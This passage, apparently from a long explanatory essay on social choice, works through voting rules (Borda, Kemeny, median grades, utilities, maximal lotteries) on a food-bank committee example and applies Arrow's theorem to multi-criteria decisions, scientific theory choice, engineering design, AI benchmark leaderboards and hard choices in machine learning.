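With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, the Borda rule gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. If the committee removes C and gives 1 point for a first place, A beats B by 3 points to 2. The rule also fails the strict test of independence, which keeps the list of alternatives fixed. If the two BCA members move C to last place, A beats B by 8 points to 7.

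C is directly below B in every ranking, as a slightly worse copy of B would be. B's supporters can therefore turn a defeat into a victory by proposing C. If they propose another copy that every voter ranks just below C, and the rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B's lead grows from 1 point to 3.

The economist Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the rule with a precise version of the argument that C's position is evidence of how strongly people feel about A and B. He imagines an observer who knows nothing about the plans, so that any way of matching a member's three utilities to them is equally likely. If the member ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is the whole distance from the highest utility to the lowest. Otherwise it is only part of that distance, so it is smaller on average. For example, if each utility is equally likely to lie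 anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the average gap is 1/2 with C in between and 1/4 otherwise. The gap in Borda points has the same ratio, since it is two points with C in between and one point otherwise.

Maskin therefore proposes *modified independence*, under which the group's order of two alternatives may depend only on how each person orders them and how many other alternatives that person puts between them. He proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that meets this condition along with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of alternatives, and two milder requirements: extra support for an alternative breaks a tie in its favour, and when separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, the merged group keeps the same winner.

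Part of the proof shows why B wins here. Suppose a third of voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If the rule put A above B, equal treatment would also require B above C and C above A, which is a cycle, so all three must tie. Under modified independence, ABC and CAB voters count the same when comparing A with B, since both put A directly above B. A and B therefore tie whenever a third of voters rank the plans BCA and the rest rank them ABC or CAB. If more than a third rank them BCA, B wins, and on the committee two fifths do.

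Modified independence still rules out vote splitting. Maskin's example, modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries, has these voters:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |

If only first places count, Trump wins, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Rubio is not between Trump and Kasich on these ballots before or after the move, so the change of winner violates modified independence.

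Plan C changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first, so it is not a spoiler of this sort. The defence of Borda seems strongest when a committee adopts a rule before anyone knows the plans. It is weaker once members can propose plans with the rule in mind, because an observer who suspects that C is a copy of B should no longer infer much from C's position in the rankings.

Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite committees by adding the condition that small changes in preferences must not affect the result too much. Fewer conditions are enough with four or more alternatives. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that, for finitely many voters, only the Borda rule, its reverse and a permanent tie then satisfy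 modified independence and equal treatment. For exactly three alternatives, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) finds other rules that satisfy both conditions and are far from Borda, so a committee with three plans needs Maskin's extra conditions.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence in another way and combines the weaker version with five widely accepted conditions to arrive at a rule called Split Cycle. This rule discards the narrowest majority in every cycle and keeps all the others. The committee's profile has no cycle, so Split Cycle chooses A.

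### Independence: the Kemeny rule

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the members' rankings. It counts one disagreement each time a member orders a pair of plans the other way round. The ranking ABC has no disagreements with the three ABC members and two with each of the two BCA members, who put both B and C above A, so its total is 4.

| Collective ranking | ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA |
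|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The rule returns ABC and the committee chooses A. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) explains that minimising disagreements is the same as minimising the total margin of the majorities that a ranking overrides. So when the majorities form a ranking, the Kemeny rule returns it.

Independence fails only when there are cycles. Suppose two of the ABC members switch to CAB. A still beats B by 3 to 2, but now B beats C by 3 to 2 and C beats A by 4 to 1. The rankings BCA and CAB tie with 6 disagreements each, so A is no longer clearly above B, although nobody has changed their order of those two. A committee that wants to follow its majorities whenever they are consistent may accept this failure.

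The rule's other drawback is computing time. A program can easily check six rankings, and even for 20 plans a method like Held and Karp's takes only a few hundred million steps. But the problem is NP-hard when the list can be any length, even with very few voters. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved this for four voters in 2001 and asked whether it also holds for three. Hardness is more difficult to prove for an odd number of voters because no pair of plans can tie, and until 2026 the smallest odd number with a proof was seven. Then the language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof for three, which Peters simplified and checked in Lean. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) gives an independent proof. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's own ranking is a solution.

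Strong agreement also makes the problem easy. Madarasi notes that if more than two thirds of voters agree on every pair, the majorities form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking. The majorities cannot form a cycle of three alternatives, because each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities in such a cycle, so all three cannot exceed two thirds. They cannot form a longer cycle either, because it would contain a cycle of three. At exactly two thirds, the problem can be NP-hard.

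For long lists with less agreement, a simple approximation is to return the member's ranking that disagrees least with the others. The number of pairs on which two members disagree is at most the sum of their disagreements with the best collective ranking. Averaging over all *k* members shows that the result has at most 2 − 2/*k* times the minimum number of disagreements, or 1.6 times for five members. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) lists methods that guarantee at most 8/5 or 11/7 times the minimum for any number of members. The 11/7 method runs two procedures and keeps the better result. One copies a random member's ranking. The other picks a random alternative, places those that a majority prefers to it above and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. Another method can get as close to the minimum as desired but is not very practical.

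### Unrestricted domain: single-peaked preferences

If some rankings cannot occur, the committee may be able to use majority voting and keep all of Arrow's other conditions. Black's condition, *single-peaked preferences*, is that the alternatives can be put in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person likes them less and less moving away from a favourite, or peak, in either direction. The committee's rankings are single-peaked in the order A, B, C, which runs from the most food to the most evenness. Three members have their peak at A and two at B.

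With an odd number of voters, the majorities then always form a ranking, with the *median voter's* favourite first. The members' favourites, in order, are A, A, A, B and B, so the middle one is A. The median voter's favourite always wins because, against any alternative to its right, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further left, and the same argument works on the other side. If one ABC member switched to BAC, the middle favourite and the winner would both be B.

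With an even number of voters, the majority ranking can fail to be transitive. If one ABC member is absent, A ties with B and with C, but everyone still prefers B to C. Transitivity would require C to be at least as good as B, since C is at least as good as A and A is at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's remedy, which is to add a "phantom" voter whose single-peaked ranking never changes. A phantom with the ranking BAC would make the result BAC. Unlike an agency that votes twice, a phantom gives no participant extra power, but whoever writes its ranking decides how ties break.

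The members' rankings may not be single-peaked. A member might rank the plans CAB, as Fay did, because B seems to do neither job well, and majorities could then cycle again. Single-peakedness suits questions with one main dimension, such as how much to spend, but it is a poor fit for dividing food among pantries, because each pantry cares about a different share.

The Borda rule can violate independence even when the profiles are single-peaked, as they were before and after the two BCA members switched to BAC. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) proves that, apart from dictatorial cases, the Borda rule meets independence only on sets of rankings with a particular cyclic structure. According to Maskin, one such set is ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings that give majority voting a cycle. In this set, anyone who prefers A to B ranks them next to each other,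 and anyone who prefers B to A ranks C between them, so the order of A and B determines the difference in their points.

### More than rankings: grades

Members could grade each plan instead of ranking them all. Suppose the grades are excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and the members give these:

| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | excellent | good | poor |
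| Fourth and fifth | poor | excellent | good |

*Median grading* ranks the plans by their middle grade. The middle grade is excellent for A, good for B and poor for C, so A wins. A cycle is impossible because grades have a fixed order, and independence holds because a plan's median depends only on its own grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into *majority judgment*. If two plans have the same median, their method removes one median grade from each and compares again.

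In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that grades were a possibility his theorem did not cover. But Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades. Suppose the third member has the same opinions as the first two but is much stricter, and grades A acceptable, B poor and C terrible. A's median falls to acceptable and B's remains good, so B wins. The third member still ranks the plans ABC, so A loses only because that member uses the words differently.

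Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, a set of grades contains no more information than the corresponding rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. The food bank can reduce this problem by tying grades to facts, for example by defining "acceptable" to mean that every pantry receives fresh milk. Members may still disagree about how much milk matters, but a shared definition keeps differences in how they use the word from deciding the result.

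### More than rankings: utilities

Numbers seem to offer more information than grades. Suppose members give each plan a utility from 0 to 10:

| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Each of the two | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 47 | 10 |

B has the highest total. But if the two BCA members measured their utility in units ten times as large, their scores would be 0, 1 and 0.5, and A would win with 30 to B's 29. Unless something fixes the size of each person's unit, the two tables contain the same information, and a rule must give the same result for both.

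Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities alone do not avoid Arrow's result. Under independence, a rule that compares two plans can use only each person's scores for those two plans. If each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, changing them can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order, such as 10 and 9 into 10 and 0. The rule can therefore use only the order of the scores, so Arrow's theorem applies.

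Comparisons between people change this. If the committee can weigh one person's gain against another's loss, it can add up utilities, as utilitarians recommend. If it can tell who is worse off, it can choose the plan whose worst-off person does best, an idea close to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. In the original table both methods choose B, which gives everyone at least 9.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives a reason to add up utilities. Its two main premises are that each member's and the committee's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that the committee is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The committee's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the committee must also prefer whatever makes someone better off and nobody worse off, one can choose weights that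 are all positive. The proof rests on the same linearity argument as the limit on Markovian rewards.

A utility of 9 for B means that the member is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C. Maskin objects that such a choice measures attitudes to risk rather than strength of feeling. The member may think B much worse than A and give it a 9 only because they dislike gambling. Maskin also doubts that attitudes to risk are relevant when the actual choice involves no uncertainty.

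The theorem does not supply the weights either. If each ABC member has a weight of 1 and each BCA member a weight of *v*, A scores 30 and B scores 27 + 20*v*, so B wins whenever *v* is above 0.15. To choose *v*, someone must compare utilities between people, which is the problem Sen identified.

Peter Diamond criticised the premise that a group should treat lotteries as a rational individual does. Suppose two equally needy pantries want the last crate. With equal weights, tossing a coin has the same weighted sum as giving the crate to the north pantry outright, but many people would consider the coin toss fairer. A committee that agrees has to reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition for its own preferences, so Harsanyi's conclusion no longer follows.

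A food bank may find it easier to compare needs than feelings. It could measure need in a common unit by counting the meals that each pantry's visitors would miss, and then add up the counts. But its members might not have chosen that measure.

### Social ordering: letting chance decide

The committee needs one plan each week, so it may not need a full ranking. Allowing intransitive ties helps little, because Gibbard's theorem then leads to an oligarchy, but allowing lotteries helps much more.

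Let *m*(*x*, *y*) be the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*, and let *p*<sub>*x*</sub> be the probability that a lottery gives to *x*. The lottery is a *maximal lottery* if, for every alternative *y*,

the sum over all *x* of *p*<sub>*x*</sub> × *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0

On average, a maximal lottery wins or ties against every alternative in majority comparisons, and therefore against every other lottery. With five members, A has a majority margin of 1 over each of the other two plans, so the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1.

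In the cycle formed by Dora, Eli and Fay, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a margin of 1. The condition becomes:

- Against A: *p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0
- Against B: *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub> ≥ 0
- Against C: *p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≥ 0

So *p*<sub>C</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>C</sub>, and all three must equal 1/3. The same calculation gives the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists, and Brandl and Brandt (2026) add in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that there is only one if the number of voters is odd. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly, even for lists too long for the Kemeny rule.

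*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) gives two main arguments for maximal lotteries. If two committees separately choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. And if someone adds a copy of B that everyone ranks next to B, the probabilities of A and C do not change, so B's supporters gain nothing by proposing near-copies. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that no rule without probabilities has both properties, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule with probabilities that has the first property and a slightly stronger version of the second. Brandl and Brandt later extended the proof from shares of voters to committees with a finite number of members.

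*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) connects the method to Arrow's theorem. The collective preference still cycles among the plans, so it gives up social ordering, but some lottery is always at least as good as every other. With at least four alternatives, this approach satisfies versions of independence and Pareto for lotteries and treats all voters alike. It assumes that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better alternative. An ABC member must therefore prefer a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C to the certainty of B, however terrible C is. This is a strong assumption for a food bank, where a bad plan could leave a pantry empty.

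Adding an alternative can also help a losing one. If Dora, Eli and Fay choose only between A and B, A wins by 2 to 1. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses the same profile to show that adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 1/3. The probabilities can also change a lot while every majority preference stays the same. If one person ranks the plans ABC, two BCA and two CAB, the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for C over A. The maximal lottery then gives A 1/5, B 3/5 and C 1/5. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies the method to comparisons of AI models, addresses this sensitivity by choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible voter populations.

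Many people would object to chance deciding an important matter. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing the United States president by lottery would be highly controversial, but they consider chance more acceptable when a small group makes the same decision repeatedly. Maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. In simulations with up to 30 alternatives, they gave a positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average, whereas random dictatorship almost always gives every alternative a positive probability.

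A lottery suits a weekly delivery plan fairly well, because bad luck can even out over a year. But if the three plans have equal chances, the probability of using the same plan in three given consecutive weeks is 1/9. The committee can avoid such runs by treating the probabilities as shares of time and using A, B and C in turn.

The food bank could even do without ballots and ask members to compare only two plans at a time. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes an urn of balls, each labelled with a plan. Each week someone draws two balls, and a random member picks the plan they prefer. The food bank uses that plan, and the other ball is relabelled with it. Occasionally someone gives a random ball a random label, so that no plan disappears for good. In the long run, each plan is chosen about as often as it would be in a maximal lottery.

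### The rules compared

The table shows what each rule chooses on the five-member profile and which of Arrow's conditions it meets. Median grades and total utility meet versions of the conditions restated for grades and utilities, if the members' grading standards or utility units are comparable. The entries for maximal lotteries apply to comparisons between lotteries. There, "partly" means that members may rank the plans in any order but must compare lotteries in the required way. The Kemeny rule needs a method for breaking ties between rankings.

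| Rule | Choice | Unrestricted domain | Social ordering | Weak Pareto | Independence | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's ranking | A or B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Majority voting on pairs | A | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters | A | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda | B | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
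| Kemeny | A | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Median grades | A or B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total utility | A or B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximal lottery | A | partly | no | yes | yes | yes |

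## Ranking by criteria instead of by voters

The proof of Arrow's theorem also works when criteria replace voters, so the theorem may apply even to someone who decides alone. For example, the food bank's manager might compare the three plans on cost, the number of meals that reach households in urgent need, and the share of deliveries that arrive on time.

| Plan | Cost | Meals for urgent need | On time |
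|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 200 | 95% |
| B | €600 | 300 | 80% |
| C | €700 | 280 | 98% |

The plans rank, from best to worst, ABC on cost, BCA on need and CAB on reliability, which are the same rankings that Dora, Eli and Fay held. If the manager prefers whichever of two plans is better on most criteria, the manager will prefer A to B because of cost and reliability, B to C because of cost and need, and C to A because of need and reliability. One person's preferences can therefore form a Condorcet cycle, just as a committee's can.

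Kenneth May, who had characterised majority voting two years earlier, used this argument in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) to explain why individuals in experiments sometimes gave circular preferences. He asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them chose in a circle. A utility function cannot represent such preferences, because the numbers it assigns always form an order.

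Later evidence is less favourable to May's account of how people choose. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that experiments with gambles did not find the cycles that several theories predict, even when a general model that includes counting criteria implied they had to appear. Software that ranks options by counting criteria will still produce a cycle on the manager's table.

Giving the criteria unequal weight does not help. If need counts twice, A and B tie at two points each, but B beats C and C beats A, each by three points to one, so the result is still not transitive. If need counts three times, it outweighs the other two together and is a dictator in Arrow's sense. With three criteria, any weighted count either has a dictator or fails to give a ranking on some profile.

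### Choosing between scientific theories

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria by which scientists judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that there are many acceptable procedures for combining them, since two reasonable scientists may weigh them differently. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies Arrow's theorem to the same problem. If each criterion only ranks the theories, and there are at least three theories, no procedure for combining the rankings meets Arrow's conditions, so it seems that none is acceptable.

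Okasha defends each of Arrow's conditions in its new setting. Non-dictatorship is the most open to doubt, because an empiricist might let fit with the data override everything else and use simplicity only to break ties. But because data contain errors, a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every measurement and still predict new ones badly. Arrow's conditions are compatible when there are only two theories, as in many famous disputes such as oxygen against phlogiston, but other scientific choices involve three or more. Climate scientists compare many models, and even a simple correlation has three candidate explanations: *x* causes *y*, *y* causes *x*, or something else causes both.

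The philosopher Susan Hurley had already objected to this use of the theorem for moral criteria in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that a voter might have ranked the same alternatives differently, whereas a moral criterion can rank them in only one way. With an unrestricted domain, a procedure must therefore handle profiles that could never occur.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, made the same objection about science and measured how much it matters. His small model of science compares seven theories by simplicity and by fit with the data. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so two criteria allow more than 2.2 billion profiles, but at most 511 can occur in the model. The simplicity ranking never changes, because a theory's simplicity is intrinsic to it. The fit ranking varies with the data,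 but some rankings are impossible. For example, the best straight line can never fit better than the best parabola, because every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero.

For the food bank, new traffic data might reverse the plans' order on reliability, but their order on route length is fixed because each plan specifies its route. If the ranking on one of three criteria is fixed, only 169 of the 2,197 possible profiles remain.

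Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted the objection but pointed out that Arrow's domain condition is stronger than the theorem needs. Many smaller sets of profiles also lead to an impossibility, so Morreau still had to show that the remaining profiles do not.

Suppose the manager compares the plans on one fixed criterion, route length, which always ranks them ABC, and one free criterion, reliability, which can rank them in any order. The manager could always put A first and order B and C by reliability. The result is always a ranking, and each pair's order depends only on how the criteria rank that pair. Weak Pareto holds because route length always favours A, so the criteria can never both favour another plan over it. Neither criterion is a dictator, because reliability cannot lift B above A, and route length cannot keep B above C when reliability favours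 C. Okasha reports a similar finding by the economist John Weymark for criteria without ties, with the drawback that a single criterion always settles at least one pair among any three alternatives.

The rule in this example is odd because route length decides between A and B but not between B and C, and nothing about the plans justifies the difference. A manager who sees new plans every week would probably want neutrality, the condition Parks, Kemp and Ng used, which requires that the same split among the criteria always lead to the same verdict. Their single-profile theorems are the main reply to Hurley, because they apply even if no criterion could have ranked anything differently.

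Morreau proves a theorem of this kind for *rich* domains, in which every possible way of ordering three alternatives by the criteria occurs somewhere, though not necessarily for the same three alternatives. With finitely many criteria, no procedure on a rich domain satisfies all three of neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Arrow's proof considers the same three alternatives in several profiles. Morreau's proof can use different sets of alternatives instead, because neutrality requires the same verdict on any two pairs that the criteria order in the same way. In Morreau's model, twelve theories and 52 possible sets of data are enough to make the domain rich.

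The remaining threat is therefore narrower than the one Okasha first raised. It may apply to a general method for comparing many theories, but not to someone who compares three theories once. Even with a general method, a scientist could reject neutrality between fields, because simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology.

### Choosing between engineering designs

Engineers have had much the same argument, apparently independently. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, argue that the theorem applies to design only indirectly, because design methods explicitly compare degrees of preference, such as how much extra weight a stronger frame is worth, and Arrow's framework does not allow such comparisons.

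The philosopher Maarten Franssen replied in 2005 that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as social choice. Gaertner (2018) reports in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* that Franssen applied Arrow's theorem to a team of engineers and to a single engineer with several criteria, and suggested that engineers study voting methods such as Kemeny's.

Scott and Antonsson also argued that engineering requirements are usually single-peaked, since less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Gaertner tests this on four designs, *a* to *d*, in order of increasing power:

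| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| High power for its weight | *c* | *b* | *d* | *a* |
| Low cost | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |

The criteria's rankings are not single-peaked, even though each criterion has a simple direction on its own scale. Single-peaked rankings must all fit one shared order of the designs. Without *c*, the rankings are *abd*, *bda* and *dab*, which form a cycle, so no such order exists.

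This refutes the argument from single peaks but not the argument from degrees of preference. Franssen is right about engineers who have only rankings, but Scott and Antonsson are right about those who can say how much of one quality is worth a given amount of another. A design team's measurements determine which case applies to it.

### When scores are comparable

Okasha's proposed solution also uses more information than rankings, following Sen's work on utilities. Whether scores help depends on how much of the information in them is arbitrary.

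| What the scores contain | What one may change for each criterion separately | Example | Avoids the impossibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | anything that keeps the order | fruitfulness of a theory | no |
| Order and relative differences | zero point and unit | temperature in °C or °F | no |
| Ratios, with no negative scores | unit | euros, meals | yes |
| Fixed numbers | nothing | probabilities | yes |

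The third row, which rests on a 1997 result by Kai-yuen Tsui and Weymark, covers the manager's table. Moving from A to B raises the number of meals by 50 per cent and the cost by 20 per cent, and these percentages stay the same if the manager counts cost in cents or meals in crates. The manager can multiply the number of meals by the share of deliveries on time and divide by the cost, which gives 0.38 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.392 for C. A change of unit multiplies all three results by the same number, so B ranks first in any units.

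Probabilities belong in the last row. Bayesian scientists multiply a theory's *prior probability* (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its *likelihood* (how probable it makes the evidence). If one theory has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.5, the second scores higher, by 0.15 to 0.12. If the first theory's likelihood rises to 0.3, it scores higher, by 0.18 to 0.15, although each criterion still ranks the two theories as before. The method meets Arrow's other conditions because it uses the sizes of the numbers.

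The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that nobody has such numbers in most interesting scientific cases, and Okasha agrees that this is true of some cases. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose verbal grades instead. Like grades from voters, these need a shared standard, so "good" for simplicity has to mean as much as "good" for accuracy.

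Scores also bring back Kuhn's problem. If the manager squares the on-time share because late food spoils, C wins, and if the manager squares the cost because money is short, A wins. Both formulas meet Arrow's conditions as well as the original does. Okasha accepts that scientists who use scores to avoid Arrow's difficulty then face Kuhn's.

### Benchmark leaderboards

Developers compare AI models on *benchmarks*, which are sets of test tasks, and publish the results as a leaderboard. If a benchmark has several tasks, someone must combine the results. The tasks then take the place of voters and the models take the place of alternatives.

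Some leaderboards average each model's rank across tasks, which amounts to the Borda rule. Della Croce and colleagues give an example about seven examiners and four candidates that works equally well for seven tasks and four models, here called W, X, Y and Z:

| Model | Sum of ranks | Sum of ranks without Z |
|---|---|---|
| W | 15 | 13 |
| X | 14 | 14 |
| Y | 16 | 15 |
| Z | 25 | – |

The lowest sum of ranks is best, so X leads. If Z's developer withdraws it, W takes the lead, even though Z comes last on five of the seven tasks. Counting pairwise majorities does not settle the order either, because W beats X on five tasks, X beats Y on five, and Y beats W on four.

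Averaging scores avoids this problem, since removing Z leaves the other averages unchanged, but it has a similar one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions on two tasks. P gets 90 and 60 per cent right and Q gets 80 and 68, so P's average is higher, by 75 to 74. Now suppose someone accidentally reverses a random fifth of the answer key for the first task. On average, an accuracy of *a* becomes 0.8*a* + 0.2(100 − *a*), which gives P 74 and Q 68. P still leads on the first task and trails on the second, but Q now has the higher average, by 68 to 67. The errors cut P's lead on the first task from 10 points to 6, which reduced that task's influence on the average.

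In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much such irrelevant changes matter on seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about the order of the models, which they call diversity, the more its overall ranking changed when they made trivial alterations. If all the tasks agree that P beats Q, shrinking the gap on one task cannot put Q ahead. But if they agree about every pair of models, one task would have been enough. The varied tasks that developers add to learn more about a model also make the overall ranking less reliable.

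This gradual trade-off is an experimental finding, and Arrow's theorem does not prove it. Hurley's objection also has some force here, because a fixed task ranks a fixed set of models in one way, but the objection is weaker than in science. The people who run a leaderboard choose the formula before they know which models developers will submit, and they can hardly treat pairs of models differently according to their names, so neutrality is a natural requirement. With many models and varied tasks, the domain may well be rich too. Morreau's theorem therefore looks more relevant than Arrow's original one.

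Rescaling each task so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1 can repair the average in the example. Guessing gets 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task, and a perfect model gets 80 per cent when a fifth of the key is reversed. P's rescaled score on the first task is therefore (90 − 50)/50 = 0.8 before the errors and (74 − 50)/30 = 0.8 after them, and P leads on average by 0.50 to 0.48 both times. The organisers must know how many answers are wrong to rescale this way. They should also fix the end points in advance, because a new model can again change the order of the others if the end points are the best and worst submissions.

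Even after perfect rescaling, a plain average treats going from guessing to a perfect score as worth the same on every task. Percentages are fixed numbers, so averaging them avoids Arrow's impossibility, but a point in translation may still matter less to a particular user than a point in arithmetic. A food bank that wants a model to answer calls in Spanish would do better to look at the results for that task than at the average.

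Other researchers have kept using rankings but chosen a better voting rule. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Marc Lanctot and colleagues (2024) look for ratings whose order approximates the Kemeny ranking. A model that is a Condorcet winner gets the top rating. Elo, a chess rating system that some leaderboards use, does not guarantee this. The work on maximal lotteries for AI evaluation drops the single ranking, so several models can share first place.

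### Options that are "on a par"

All these methods assume that any two options are either equally good or one is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's main argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. Someone who has tried both may find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet, since pie with cream is tastier than plain pie. Yet the person may still not find it tastier than the sorbet, which would mean that the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty.

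No single score can represent this pattern. If neither plain dessert is better, they must have the same score. Cream raises the pie's score, so pie with cream must score higher than sorbet.

One might object that the person is unsure which dessert they prefer. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them, so someone who has tasted both lacks no relevant fact. This isn't wholly convincing, because someone could misjudge small differences in their own enjoyment. But the argument needs only one real case of parity, and choices between careers or charities are better candidates than desserts.

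Goodman uses the argument to criticise AI systems that learn what people want from their choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which gives each outcome a single number. A system that observes someone choosing pie over sorbet will infer that pie is at least as good for them, when the two may only be on a par. Goodman applies the same idea to rival definitions of fairness and concludes that only people can commit themselves to one of them. The argument shows that one number per option leaves something out, but not that a program must use only one number.

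Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, argues that the two main kinds of method for handling several objectives cannot recognise hard choices either. Under a weighted sum, one option is always better or the two are equal. Pareto comparison leaves too many pairs unranked. On the food bank's original scores for food and evenness, neither a plan scoring (9, 9) nor plan A at (10, 2) dominates the other, yet hardly anyone would find that choice hard.

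Wang recommends an ensemble, a group of models or settings that work together, as the most promising way to recognise hard choices. One simple version uses a range of weights and calls one plan better only if it wins at every weight in the range. Suppose the weight on food may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Plan | Food, evenness | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
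| A with extra food | 10.5, 2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| New plan | 9, 9 | 9 | 9 |

The new plan beats all the others, and A and C both beat B. But A and C are unranked, and they stay unranked when A gains half a point of food, even though the improved A is better than the original at every weight. This is Chang's pattern. A would beat C if it improved enough to deliver more than 14 points of food.

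So a program can work with an incomplete ranking, but someone must choose a suitable range of weights. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9, the program could no longer rank even the new plan above A, because A scores 9.2 at a weight of 0.9. With a very narrow range, the program would behave almost like an ordinary weighted sum.

A program that picks freely between unranked options can also end up worse off after a series of switches. It might start with the improved A, switch to C because C is not worse, and then switch to the original A for the same reason. It would end up with half a point less food and nothing in return. The designer can prevent this with a rule against taking any option that is worse than one the program has already given up. But the program must then keep a record of what it gave up, so its choice depends on past options as well as current ones.

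The range of weights also only identifies a hard choice. Wang argues that people can resolve one by deliberating, but that no known technique lets a machine-learning system do so, because such a system cannot change its own goals. According to Chang, people resolve a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, which creates a reason to choose it. For example, the manager might decide that the food bank is committed above all to reaching everyone, and lower the top of the range from 0.6 to 0.49. C then beats A at every remaining weight.

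## Guarding against people who misreport their preferences

The comparison of voting rules assumed that the five committee members report their preferences honestly. Three of them rank the plans ABC and two rank them BCA, so honest Borda scores are 7 for B and 6 for A. If one ABC member reports ACB instead, B loses a point and ties with A on 6, and A wins if ties break alphabetically. The member gets A instead of B by falsely ranking C, which had no chance of winning, above B.

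Other members can misreport too. If all three ABC members report ACB and the two BCA members respond with CBA, C wins with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for B. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a neutral term for such misreporting, but here it leaves everyone worse off, because B would have won with honest reports and all five members prefer B to C.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

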